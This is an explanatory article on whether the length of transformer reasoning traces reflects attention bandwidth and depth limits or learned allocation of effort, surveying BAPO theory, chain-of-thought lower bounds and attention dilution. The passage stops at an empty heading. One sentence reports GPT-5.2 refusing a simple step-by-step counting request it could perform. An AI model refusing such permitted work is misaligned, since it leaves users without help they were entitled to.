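# Does reasoning length in transformers reflect attention limits or deliberate allocation of effort?

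## What has to be explained, and the explanations on offer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Reasoning length is the number of tokens (in some experiments, of marked steps) between the question and the final answer. It may range from a few dozen tokens for a simple sum to many thousands for a competition problem.

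Researchers disagree about what determines the length of a model's reasoning text. The text may be long because the network can handle only a little of a problem at a time, or because training has left the model with a tendency to use tokens where they are likely to help. If the first explanation is right, a larger or differently built network should shorten the text, whereas if the second is right, a larger penalty on tokens should.

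### How a transformer writes a chain of thought

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the transformer again. The model produces both its chain of thought and its final answer this way, one token at a time.

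Inside the network, each token position has a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it holds what the network has computed at that position so far. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately, and an attention part, which brings in information from other positions.

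The attention part consists of heads that run side by side. At every position, each head computes three short vectors from the residual stream. The query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a position has to offer, and the value carries the content that the head will pass on. The head multiplies the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to *i*, and a function named softmax turns these scores into weights:

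$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the key. The weights are positive and add up to one, so each head delivers a single weighted average of value vectors to position *i*, however long the text is. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them at each new step.

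In this design, a result that the network reaches in its twentieth layer can feed only into higher layers, at the same position or at later ones, so the computation for one token ends at the top of the stack. Once the token is written down, it goes back in at the bottom and the network makes another full pass. Longer reasoning therefore allows more computation in sequence. The written text also stores partial results for later steps to use. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the neuroscientist Andrea de Varda describes this as giving models "more space to perform the actual computations".

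Engineers train models to use that space through reinforcement learning on final answers. The model writes many attempts at problems with known solutions. A program checks each final answer, and training adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward applies to the whole text rather than to individual lines, so anything that often occurs in successful attempts can become more frequent, whether or not it helped. Developers can also add a penalty for each additional reasoning token.

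### Length rises with difficulty, but unevenly

*ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, two of them reasoning models, on 790 problems collected from three programming-contest sites. For most models, the chain of thought, measured in characters, grew by about 30% from easy to medium problems but by only about 15% from medium to hard. The reasoning models' chains grew by 60% and then by 15%, but they were already much longer on easy problems and averaged about 10,000 characters.

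Yang and colleagues take the flattening as a sign of too little reasoning on hard problems, but it could also reflect deliberate allocation of effort. QwQ-32B-Preview, the best model in the comparison, solved about 41% of the easy problems at the first attempt, under 3% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. A model that allocated tokens by their expected benefit would also stop adding them where they almost never lead to a solution.

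Length rises more steadily in *MME-Reasoning* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which sorts image-based logic questions into easy, medium and hard. Every type of model examined wrote more at each harder level, though the increases varied widely. OpenAI's o4-mini added as many as 5,000 tokens and Seed1.5-VL as many as 3,000, while the ordinary chat models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL added no more than 300. Some of the extra text looks wasteful. On a chess puzzle that asks for one mating move, o4-mini produced as many as 24,600 tokens, and Yuan and colleagues saw models return to the same line of reasoning up to seven times.

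Difficulty labels are coarse, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, built questions with a known number of steps. Each of 40 templates has 30 variants, and variant *N* requires the same operation *N* times. For nine of ten models, the rank correlation between *N* and average length was about 0.97 or higher. They averaged length over all 40 templates before computing the correlation, which removes much of the noise. On a broader set of questions, *GIM* (2026) reports that token use grows roughly exponentially with a calibrated difficulty score, across model families and thinking settings.

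Although reasoning length rises with the amount of work, Zhang and colleagues found that it fails stricter tests of whether the two match. If length followed the amount of work, a prompt containing two unrelated questions should take about as many tokens as the two questions take separately. In 250 such pairs, the lengths differed from that sum by 32% to 53%, depending on the model. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on a longer question that contained it, and it answered the squaring question correctly less often. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025), which covers models that take images and text, reports that thinking mode roughly doubles the smaller models' median length on easy questions, where the extra text helps least.

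### The comparison with human response times

A separate line of work measures difficulty by how long people take. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, recorded how long volunteers spent on a set of problems and how many tokens a reasoning model wrote on the same ones. The published version covers seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles with coloured grids took the most of both. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between human time and token count for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across tasks. The across-task figure is based on seven task averages, so the within-task figure is more informative.

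Later results are more modest. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events, over 160 items. Long items take longer to read, so he removed the effect of prompt length. Across seven open reasoning models, the remaining correlation between the models' token counts and people's response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, or 5% to 30% of the variation. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20, which Arthur could not reliably distinguish from that of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

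Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found a link between reasoning length and difficulty in three frontier models. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found the link in o4-mini but reports no general correspondence across reasoning models. The link therefore holds on many tasks, but loosely enough that something besides difficulty must also affect length.

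### Four accounts of the same pattern

Suppose a question lists sixty swaps among ten cups and asks where the ball ends up. Answering it is a case of state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of a situation as a sequence of operations changes it. A reasoning model will probably write a line for every swap or every few swaps. There are four explanations for this.

- On the attention-limit account, reasoning is long because attention bandwidth is too small to solve the problem in fewer steps. Attention bandwidth is the amount of distinct information that the attention layers can bring to one position when the network computes the next token. The heads cannot deliver all sixty swaps intact to a single position, so the model works through a few at a time.
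- On the depth-limit account, reasoning is long because a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of sequential work per token. Even if all sixty swaps arrived intact, the network would have to apply them in order and could run out of layers.
- On the allocation account, length depends causally on an estimate of what further reasoning would gain and cost. The model writes out the swaps because the gain looks worth the tokens, and would write less if tokens cost more or a rough guess were good enough.
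- On the training-habit account, length reproduces regularities of the training data or side effects of the training objective. Worked solutions to such puzzles usually have one line per swap, and the model continues in the same style.

People often use "capacity" for both of the architectural limits and for two others, which causes confusion. Attention bandwidth is at most *H* × *d* × *p* bits per position in each layer, where *H* is the number of heads, *d* is the number of entries in each value vector and *p* is the number of usable bits per entry. The usable amount is lower because each head delivers an average in which separate items blur together. If answering in one step would require a load of *W* bits (the information that must be available at that step) and attention can deliver only *B*, the model has to spread the work over at least *W*/*B* steps. This estimate is rough because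 the model can do some of the work in advance at the positions of the question itself.

Network depth limits how many sequential operations a transformer can do in one pass. If a problem needs *S* operations in sequence and each layer can do one, a network with *L* layers needs about *S*/*L* passes. Adding layers would reduce that number, but widening the attention heads would not.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process. It limits how long the reasoning can be but doesn't explain why the reasoning is long. A model can hold a million tokens in its context window and still use only a small part of them to predict the next one.

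Another explanation is limited reliability, since errors accumulate across steps. Zhang and colleagues formalise the simplest case, in which every step must succeed and each does so independently with the same probability. Accuracy then falls exponentially with the number of steps. At 99% per step, a hundred steps all succeed only about 37% of the time. Such errors can favour shorter text, which has fewer chances to fail, or longer text, which leaves room for checking. This is one reason accuracy can peak at a certain length and decline beyond it.

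### What "deliberate" can mean for a network

The everyday word suggests awareness, which none of these experiments measures. A testable meaning comes from research on how people decide whether to go on thinking. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, uses a standard formula for the value of one more unit of computation:

$$\mathrm{mVOC}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\right] - \kappa$$

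Here $s_t$ is the state after *t* units of reasoning, $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping there with the best answer available, and κ is the cost of another unit. Continuing is worthwhile while the result is positive. In this sense, a model allocates effort deliberately if it adjusts its reasoning length to the expected gain and the cost when an experimenter changes either one and holds everything else fixed.

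Difficulty is not a term in the formula and matters only through the gain, which may be zero for a hopeless problem. The allocation account therefore predicts that length should level off or fall once a problem is clearly out of reach. A simple rule that harder problems get longer reasoning does not predict this.

The formula counts only the benefit of the next step, which is a weakness for some problems. Halfway through the sixty swaps, a guess about the ball is hardly better than it was at the start, so a strict one-step rule would end the reasoning at once. A sensible estimate has to include the benefit of all the remaining steps.

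People seem to allocate thought roughly according to its value. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million online chess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. Players thought longer in positions where further computation was more beneficial, and the relationship was stronger among better players. To show the same for a language model, a study would have to relate the model's reasoning length to an independent measure of the value of further reasoning on each problem.

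The allocation could happen either during a run or during training. During a run, the network might form an estimate for the problem at hand and continue or stop accordingly. Alternatively, training on many problems with outputs of many lengths might have produced a fixed policy, such as "write about this much for questions of this type", that involves no estimate during the run. Such a policy can also produce sensible lengths, as long as new problems resemble the old ones. Neither possibility implies conscious deliberation, just as a chess program can divide its clock time among its moves without deliberating consciously.

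Hu and Wang argue for the fixed policy. They ran two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on six tasks at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlation between reasoning length and human response times stayed almost the same across settings, and they conclude that training had fixed the allocation in advance. This evidence is weak because the effort setting changed the length only modestly, and hardly at all on arithmetic, so there was little reason for the correlation to change. They also acknowledge that their statistical tests were inconclusive. Furthermore, a correlation stays the same when every length grows by the same factor, so a model could respond strongly to the setting without changing the correlation.

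### Why the correlation cannot decide

All four accounts predict longer text on harder problems. Harder problems tend to involve more information and more sequential operations, so both architectural limits would require more steps. Further reasoning also often helps more on harder problems, at least while a solution is within reach. Finally, harder problems come with longer worked solutions in the training data. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) make this last point against de Varda and colleagues in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, arguing that the models may simply reproduce the pairing of hard problems with long worked solutions.

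Vankov and colleagues also changed the length of the trace in gpt-oss-120b, down to no trace at all, and accuracy barely moved in five of six tasks. Much of the text on those tasks was evidently unnecessary, which is hard to reconcile with both architectural accounts and with any claim that the model allocates tokens well. The result is less informative about problems that the model cannot solve without writing. *Think Fast* (2026) provides some evidence about those. Models tend to do worse without a chain of thought on questions that draw more reasoning tokens, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 for o3-mini. This links length to need, but it is again a correlation across questions, and it could arise because models have learned by imitation to write more when a question looks hard.

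Two attempts to rule out the training-habit account only narrow it. Arthur chose his task because nothing in the form of an item shows how hard it is, so a model could not match length to difficulty by recognising a type of problem. But a model that has learned to go back and forth between two plausible stories would still write more when both are plausible. Hu and Wang point to earlier work on smaller models trained to copy a reasoning model's traces. The smaller models' average correlation with human response times was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they copied. Imitation of long demonstrations is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but side effects of reinforcement learning could still contribute.

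Wang compares attempts at the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty between problems. Across the coloured-grid puzzles, the models' reasoning traces tended to be longer on problems that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. Within a problem, however, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts had traces about a quarter longer than their successful ones. The differences went in the same directions on intuitive-reasoning questions. But on a relational-reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

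The data contain only one attempt per model and problem, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same model. Even so, the result shows that two models can take long on the same problems and still differ in when they persist.

Long failures are also consistent with several explanations. The model could be continuing because the estimated gain is still high, because it lacks the bandwidth or depth to finish, or because it has picked up a habit of hedging. At comparable lengths, Wang found more hedging in failed traces on the grid puzzles and more repetition on the relational task. He proposes randomly assigning token budgets to the same model and problem, which would show whether the extra text raises the chance of success.

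### Limits and allocation can both be at work

The attention-limit account and the allocation account are compatible, though they are often set against each other. In the formula above, the gain from another step depends on how much the network can do in one step. Suppose a problem needs at least *W*/*B* steps, each step carries a penalty κ, and a correct answer is worth *R*. A sensible policy writes about *W*/*B* steps if *R* is greater than κ*W*/*B*, and otherwise guesses straight away. The length then depends on both the bandwidth and the penalty per step. The same holds for depth, with *S*/*L* in place of *W*/*B*.

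A more useful question is therefore which factor changes reasoning length when the others stay fixed. Comparisons between models of different sizes rarely hold the other factors fixed. *When to Think and When to Look* reports that moving to the next larger model often saves about as many tokens as moving to an easier class of question. A larger model may have wider layers, more layers and better-learned shortcuts, and any of these could explain the saving.

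Retraining a network without changing its layers or heads gives a cleaner comparison, because any change in behavior comes from training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on correct solutions, selected so that the solutions to two separate questions were together as long as the solution to the combined question. The model's average deviation from that sum fell from 53% to 31%, and its accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. The result leaves open whether the model acquired a better habit or a better estimate of what each question requires.

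## Problems that force a transformer to write intermediate steps

Retraining can shorten a model's reasoning only if the network can reach the answer in fewer steps. Theorists have proved that for some problems it cannot, at least for simplified versions of a transformer. Some proofs rely on limited attention bandwidth and others on limited depth.

### The BAPO model of limited attention

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, propose a simplified transformer called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. In a transformer, each position can draw only on earlier positions. If the input is cut in two at any point, the network processes the first part (the prefix) without knowing the second (the suffix), so its work on the prefix has to be useful for every possible continuation. A BAPO has three parts:

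- The prefix oracle *f* reads only the prefix and passes on a summary of at most *a* bits.
- The attention function *g* knows the suffix and picks out single tokens from the prefix, of which at most *b* get through. It judges each token separately.
- The suffix oracle *h* receives the summary, the picked tokens with their positions, and the whole suffix, and gives the answer.

If $p(x_1 \dots x_n)$ is the correct answer for the input $x_1 \dots x_n$, the BAPO solves the problem when

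$$h\big(f(x_1 \dots x_k),\, G,\, x_{k+1} \dots x_n,\, k\big) = p(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

for every cut *k*. Here *G* is the set of picked tokens. If *g* marks more than *b* tokens, the answer has to be right whichever *b* of them get through. The three functions have unlimited computing power, so a BAPO can fail only because too little information crosses the cut.

Schnabel and colleagues call *a* the prefix bandwidth and *b* the attention bandwidth. The attention-limit account concerns both, since attention heads in a real transformer carry summaries as well as single tokens.

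A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard if the required values grow with the input. Looking up the item at a given position in a list is easy, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Parity, the problem of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is also easy because *f* only has to pass on the parity of the prefix, a single bit. The puzzle with sixty swaps among ten cups is easy too if the text gives the starting cup first, because four bits are enough to record which cup hides the ball at the cut, however many swaps there are.

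Majority is the problem of deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros. It is BAPO-hard because *f* has to pass on a count, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for a string of length $n$. That is only eight bits for 200 items, so a BAPO-hard problem may still require *f* to pass on very little information at ordinary sizes.

### Reachability on a small graph

In graph reachability, the input lists a graph's edges and names two nodes, *s* and *t*, and the task is to say whether a path leads from *s* to *t*. Schnabel and colleagues illustrate their proof that the problem is BAPO-hard with a graph of 27 nodes and 24 edges, forming three separate paths of nine nodes each.

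Three edges, one for each path, connect each pair of neighbouring columns of nodes. Rewiring the three edges between one such pair gives 3! = 6 different graphs, each connecting the three starting nodes to the three end nodes in a different way. Suppose the cut comes right after the list of edges and *f* passes on two bits. Two bits allow only four summaries, so at least two of the six graphs share a summary. Those two graphs differ on some question of the form "does this start lead to that end?". Because *h* receives the same information about both graphs, it gives the same answer to that question for both, which is wrong for one of them.

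Attention could get around this by picking out the rewired edges. To prevent that, the proof uses decoys. For each possible question, the edges that *g* would pick are made the same in all the graphs, so they reveal nothing. On 27 nodes the decoys leave few edges to rewire, but a larger graph leaves many. With ten paths of 100 nodes each and one edge let through (*b* = 1), there are 100 possible questions, so the decoys use up at most 100 of the 990 edges. The 990 edges form 99 columns of ten, so at least one column contains no more than one decoy. Its other nine edges can be wired in 9! = 362,880 ways, and *f* needs 19 bits to tell them apart.

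In one version of the theorem, a BAPO fails on graphs with *m* edges if *a* grows more slowly than $m^{1/3}\log m$ and *b* more slowly than $m^{1/3}$. Reachability remains hard even if the BAPO has a fixed number of attention rounds, each building on the last.

This is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some graphs, not necessarily typical ones, defeat a BAPO. Nineteen bits is also very little for a residual stream of several thousand numbers, so the theorem applies to real models only if the amount they can reliably pass on is much less than their size suggests. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that it is, and call this amount a model's effective bandwidth.

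### Tests on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

To test the conjecture, Schnabel and colleagues gave BAPO-easy and BAPO-hard problems to a larger and a smaller version each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. They saw 100 examples of each problem at each of four input sizes, about 6, 50, 100 and 200. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions.

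On the three main hard problems (reachability, majority and a search for three numbers that sum to zero), no model did better than guessing on inputs of size 200. Most models did well on the main easy problems at every size. The larger versions were generally more accurate, but their accuracy on the hard problems also fell as the inputs grew.

The pattern also appeared in more natural tasks. The models were much better at finding the one negative review in a set of hotel reviews, which resembles looking up an item, than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive. They also did poorly at tracing a variable through a series of assignments in Python code, a form of reachability.

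The reachability result also fits the depth-limit account. The test graphs were two separate paths, so at 200 nodes a model following one path edge by edge would need up to 99 operations in sequence. Majority is a cleaner test because it needs no long sequence of operations. The test lists were almost balanced, with 101 items of one kind and 100 of the other at the largest size, so a rough estimate of the counts would not have helped.

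Still, an exact count up to 201 takes only eight bits. Either the effective bandwidth of these models is tiny, or they fail for another reason, such as never having learned to count in a single pass. Schnabel and colleagues say they do not know what causes the limit, and suggest that low bandwidth may even help a model generalise. They also think that adding layers, heads or vector entries might not raise the bandwidth. If so, the limit is partly a result of training, and a larger network would not necessarily write fewer intermediate steps.

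### How writing reduces the bandwidth needed

Schnabel and colleagues also prove that a chain of thought removes the bandwidth problem. A BAPO with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 that uses a chain of thought can solve any problem that a computer program can decide.

In the proof, the BAPO simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. After each operation, the BAPO writes out the whole tape again, along with the machine's current state. Each operation changes the tape only around one place, so every new symbol depends on only a few symbols in the previous copy. Each step is easy, but the number of steps may be impractical. The theorem also needs a different BAPO for each maximum input size, although the bandwidth stays the same.

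In the experiments, a chain of thought of up to about 250 words helped the ordinary models modestly, and mainly on smaller inputs. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. But they were also trained to use a chain of thought, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from length alone.

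### The separate limit set by depth

The BAPO model cannot explain why a transformer would have to write intermediate steps for the cup puzzle, which needs only four bits across any cut, but the depth argument can. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes state tracking as a repeated update, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where each state depends on the previous state and the next piece of input. The network has to compute $s_t$ in a higher layer than $s_{t-1}$, so a long series of updates runs out of layers unless the model writes the current state as a token and starts again from the bottom layer.

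Mozer and colleagues give an example with the ambiguous word "bank," in which a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In a study of the model Gemma 2 9B by Lepori and colleagues, the network resolved the word to "river bank" only in its deeper layers. The lower layers at later positions could not use that result, so two inferences in a row were enough here to cause mistakes, such as predicting a cash machine at the bank.

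*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formalizes the argument. A transformer's depth limits it to a constant number of sequential operations, and writing *T* steps raises that limit to *T*. The result assumes a fixed depth and relies on widely accepted conjectures about computational complexity.

One of these conjectures is that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can count. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but its gates are simpler. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The hardest kind of state tracking, which includes the cup puzzle, is as hard as anything in NC¹. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) therefore concludes that, if the conjecture is true, no fixed-depth transformer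 can do this kind of state tracking for inputs of every length.

The conclusion is about arbitrarily long inputs, so it may not apply to sixty swaps. Two rearrangements in a row can be combined into one, so a network could reduce 60 swaps to 30 rearrangements, then 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takes six rounds instead of sixty, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. The earlier estimate of *S*/*L* passes assumes that the network makes updates one at a time, so it is too high for a network that has learned this method.

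Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that about log *n* layers are necessary and sufficient for a large family of such problems. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. For puzzles of ordinary size, limited depth may therefore force a model to write intermediate steps only because it has not learned the shortcut that uses log *n* layers.

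How far intermediate steps can make up for a transformer's limited depth depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), logarithmic growth adds little and is still not enough for reachability on large directed graphs, while linear growth adds much more. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) cites proofs that linear growth is enough for every finite-state problem, meaning one in which the situation can take only a fixed number of forms. These proofs allow the precision of the network's numbers to grow slowly with the length of the text.

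### The minimum number of steps for parity

Proving that a problem needs a certain number of steps requires ruling out every shorter chain of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and heads, but allow vectors of any width and a different network for each input length. The bounds hold for the worst input of each length and do not depend on any unproven conjecture.

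Parity shows how the argument works. For the string 10110010, a model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit. The last entry is the answer, so a string of *N* bits takes *N* steps.

Suppose that a shorter chain with *T* steps also worked. Amiri and colleagues prove that one can fix some of the input bits, leaving at least half of them open, so that every value inside the network depends on at most *c* of the open bits. The number *c* depends on the number of layers *L* and heads *H* but not on *N*. Fixing another *cHL* bits per step is then enough to determine every token of the chain, including the answer. But the parity of a string remains undetermined until all its bits are fixed. The chain must therefore be long enough to use up all the open bits:

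$$T \ge \frac{N}{2cHL}$$

This minimum doubles when the input doubles. More layers or heads can reduce it by a constant factor, but wider vectors don't. The theorem gives no practical value for *c*, but training experiments suggest what is achievable. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left out some of the intermediate parities. The models still succeeded when they wrote about every third one, which would mean 34 steps for 100 bits, 67 for 200 and 134 for 400.

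Under these assumptions, extra passes through the network are not enough, and the model also needs to write down its partial results. If it writes only dots before its answer, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any power of the input length.

Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for other problems. Finding the median of a list and computing the middle digit of a product both require a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. For reachability, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to |*E*| log |*V*|, where |*E*| is the number of edges and |*V*| the number of nodes. For each of these problems, they also describe a chain of thought whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

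In the BAPO model, by contrast, parity needs no intermediate steps, because a BAPO's prefix oracle can compute anything, whereas a hard-attention transformer has to compute the parity with a limited number of heads and layers. Transformers with the averaging attention that real models use can solve parity in one pass, and researchers have constructed examples, but training does not find such solutions for long inputs. Hahn and Rofin, whose work Amiri and colleagues build on, explain that changing any single bit changes the answer, so the weights must be very finely tuned. In practice, a model may have to write out a parity problem because training does not find a direct solution, even though its architecture allows one.

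### Minimum token counts in the BAPO model

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, extend the decoy argument to chains of thought. They place decoys for every reasoning step, so that the transformer writes the same chain and gives the same answer for two inputs whose correct answers differ. This works if the chain is short enough to leave room for all the decoys. The number of tokens in the chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for majority and the three-number search, and at least in proportion to the number of edges for reachability.

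The bounds hold for a fixed bandwidth and apply to the worst input of each size. They also require that the chain's vocabulary not be much larger than the input's, since otherwise a single token could store an arbitrarily large count.

Meaningful upper limits were harder to establish because the prefix oracle has unlimited computing power. An ordinary BAPO can therefore solve any yes-or-no problem, even one that no computer can solve, by copying out the input once, which takes only *n* + 1 tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues prevent this by requiring that a BAPO of the same bandwidth could also compute the summary. With this restriction, majority needs at most about *n* log *n* tokens, the three-number search about *n*, and reachability about the square of the number of nodes.

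Some BAPO-hard problems need only a short chain of thought. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to follow these links for a given number of hops. One token per hop is enough, so ten hops take ten tokens even in a list of a million entries.

| Problem | Information that must cross a cut | One pass with fixed depth | Minimum chain of thought |
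|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of *n* bits | 1 bit | Possible in theory, but hard to learn | Proportional to *n* with hard attention; none for a BAPO |
| Majority of *n* bits | About $\log_2 n$ bits | Possible in theory | At least proportional to *n* for a BAPO |
| *n* swaps among ten cups | 4 bits | Impossible for large *n*, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Proportional to *n* with hard attention; none for a BAPO |
| Reachability with *m* edges | Grows with *m* | Impossible for large graphs, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | At least proportional to *m* for a BAPO |

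The entry for the cup puzzle with hard attention follows from the parity result. If each 1 in a string stands for a swap of the same two cups, the ball's final position gives the string's parity.

### Why real models write more than the minimum

Tomlinson and colleagues compared their bounds with the behavior of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 examples per size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance on all three hard problems as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right at every effort setting, and its token count grew roughly linearly with input size. On three BAPO-easy problems it used far fewer tokens, and the token count often levelled off.

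This agrees with the theory, but the other accounts also predict longer text for larger inputs. An experiment that limited the length directly gives better evidence. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for a visible chain of thought of exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On reachability and the three-number search, the two lower limits recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and performance declined as the inputs grew. With 200 words, accuracy was close to perfect even at the largest size, so some amount of writing was evidently necessary.

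In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 succeeded with 200 words, which Tomlinson and colleagues take as a sign that its internal reasoning is considerably longer than necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and on the three-number search with 101 items, or 80 to 90 tokens per item, yet it was right only about three-quarters of the time on majority at the larger sizes. A minimum length proportional to the input cannot explain why one model writes so much more than another on the same problem.

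A model may also write less than it needs. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count the ones in a list step by step, it often refused or gave a wrong total without the steps. With internal reasoning, it solved the same problem almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity did not cause the short answers.

The theorems don't determine a model's effective bandwidth, or therefore how many tokens a given problem requires. So far, researchers have inferred low bandwidth mainly from failures on problems that need a lot of it, which makes it a weak explanation of those failures. An independent estimate would have to come from the network itself or from a task with a known load, such as a permutation puzzle. It would also have to account for attention dilution, which could reduce bandwidth as the chain of thought grows.

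## How attention and stored information degrade as the text grows

The theorems on minimum chain length assume that attention bandwidth is fixed. In a trained transformer, it may fall during a run because every token the model writes competes for attention at all later positions. Attention dilution is the resulting drop in attention weight on a relevant token. The network's internal encoding of the same information can also change as the text grows, which is a loss of representation stability.

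### How much weight a relevant token keeps

Suppose one token contains what the next step needs, and a head gives it a score that exceeds the score of every other token by *D*. Among *n* tokens, the softmax gives it the weight

$$a = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}$$

For *D* = 10, $e^D$ is about 22,000. The token's weight is about 0.96 at *n* = 1,000, 0.69 at 10,000 and 0.18 at 100,000. To keep the weight constant, *D* has to grow with the logarithm of *n*. If the text becomes a hundred times as long, *D* has to increase by ln 100, about 4.6, so a *D* of 14.6 would bring the weight back to 0.96 at 100,000 tokens.

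Information can survive a low attention weight. At a weight of 0.18, the relevant token still has 22,000 times the weight of any single competitor. If the competitors' value vectors roughly cancel out, the head's output shrinks but keeps its direction, and later layers could rescale it. Dilution does more harm when the competitors' values add up to something misleading.

The formula assumes that *D* cannot grow with the text and that all competitors have the same score. Both assumptions can partly fail in trained models. Fixed weights and vectors of limited length cap the scores, but training can set the cap high, and a modest increase in *D* can offset a much longer text. Competitors' scores are also rarely equal. If 1,000 tokens score 10 below the relevant token and another 99,000 score 20 below it, the relevant token's weight is about 0.96. The number of close competitors therefore matters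 much more than the length of the text. Some newer models also use sparse attention, in which each position attends to only a selection of earlier tokens.

Chains of thought, however, tend to produce close competitors. After forty swaps in the cup puzzle, the text may contain forty similar lines that give the ball's position, and only the last one is current.

### When training produces sharp attention

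How well a model resists dilution depends partly on the task it learned from. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, analysed a one-layer transformer that learns state tracking by gradient descent. The input lists the updates, and the chain of thought gives the state after each one. To write the next state, the model uses its attention layer to find the two clauses that give the next update and the current state, and its feed-forward layer then applies the update. In a longer problem, the feed-forward layer does the same work at each step, but the attention layer has more irrelevant clauses to exclude.

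On some tasks, exactly one update leads from any state to any other. Turning a dial is an example, since only one turn takes it from 2 to 5. Huang and colleagues prove that on such tasks, training on problems of one and two steps concentrates nearly all attention on the two relevant clauses. The remaining attention is at most of the order of $d^{-c}$, where *d* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. The model can therefore solve problems of up to about $d^{c}$ steps, far more than the one or two it trained on.

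For tasks in which the updates are arbitrary permutations, Huang and colleagues could guarantee only a doubling of the training length. Of the 120 permutations of five items, 24 move a given item to a given place, so a randomly chosen wrong clause leads to the right next state one time in five. Training therefore often fails to penalise attention to the wrong clause, and can end before attention is sharp. The cup puzzle has a similar problem, as 36 of the 45 possible swaps among ten cups leave any given cup in place. In experiments, the model handled much longer problems on a six-position dial task but generalised poorly on permutations of five items.

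Further training can correct this. Huang and colleagues analyse a scheme in which a model trains on its own solutions to problems of the length it can already solve, which lets it solve problems twice as long, and then repeats the process. After a number of rounds proportional to log *d*, it can solve the longest problems that the vocabulary allows. The proof covers a very simple network without position information, but the architecture stays the same throughout, so dilution in a trained model does not by itself show an architectural limit.

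### Over-squashing and representational collapse

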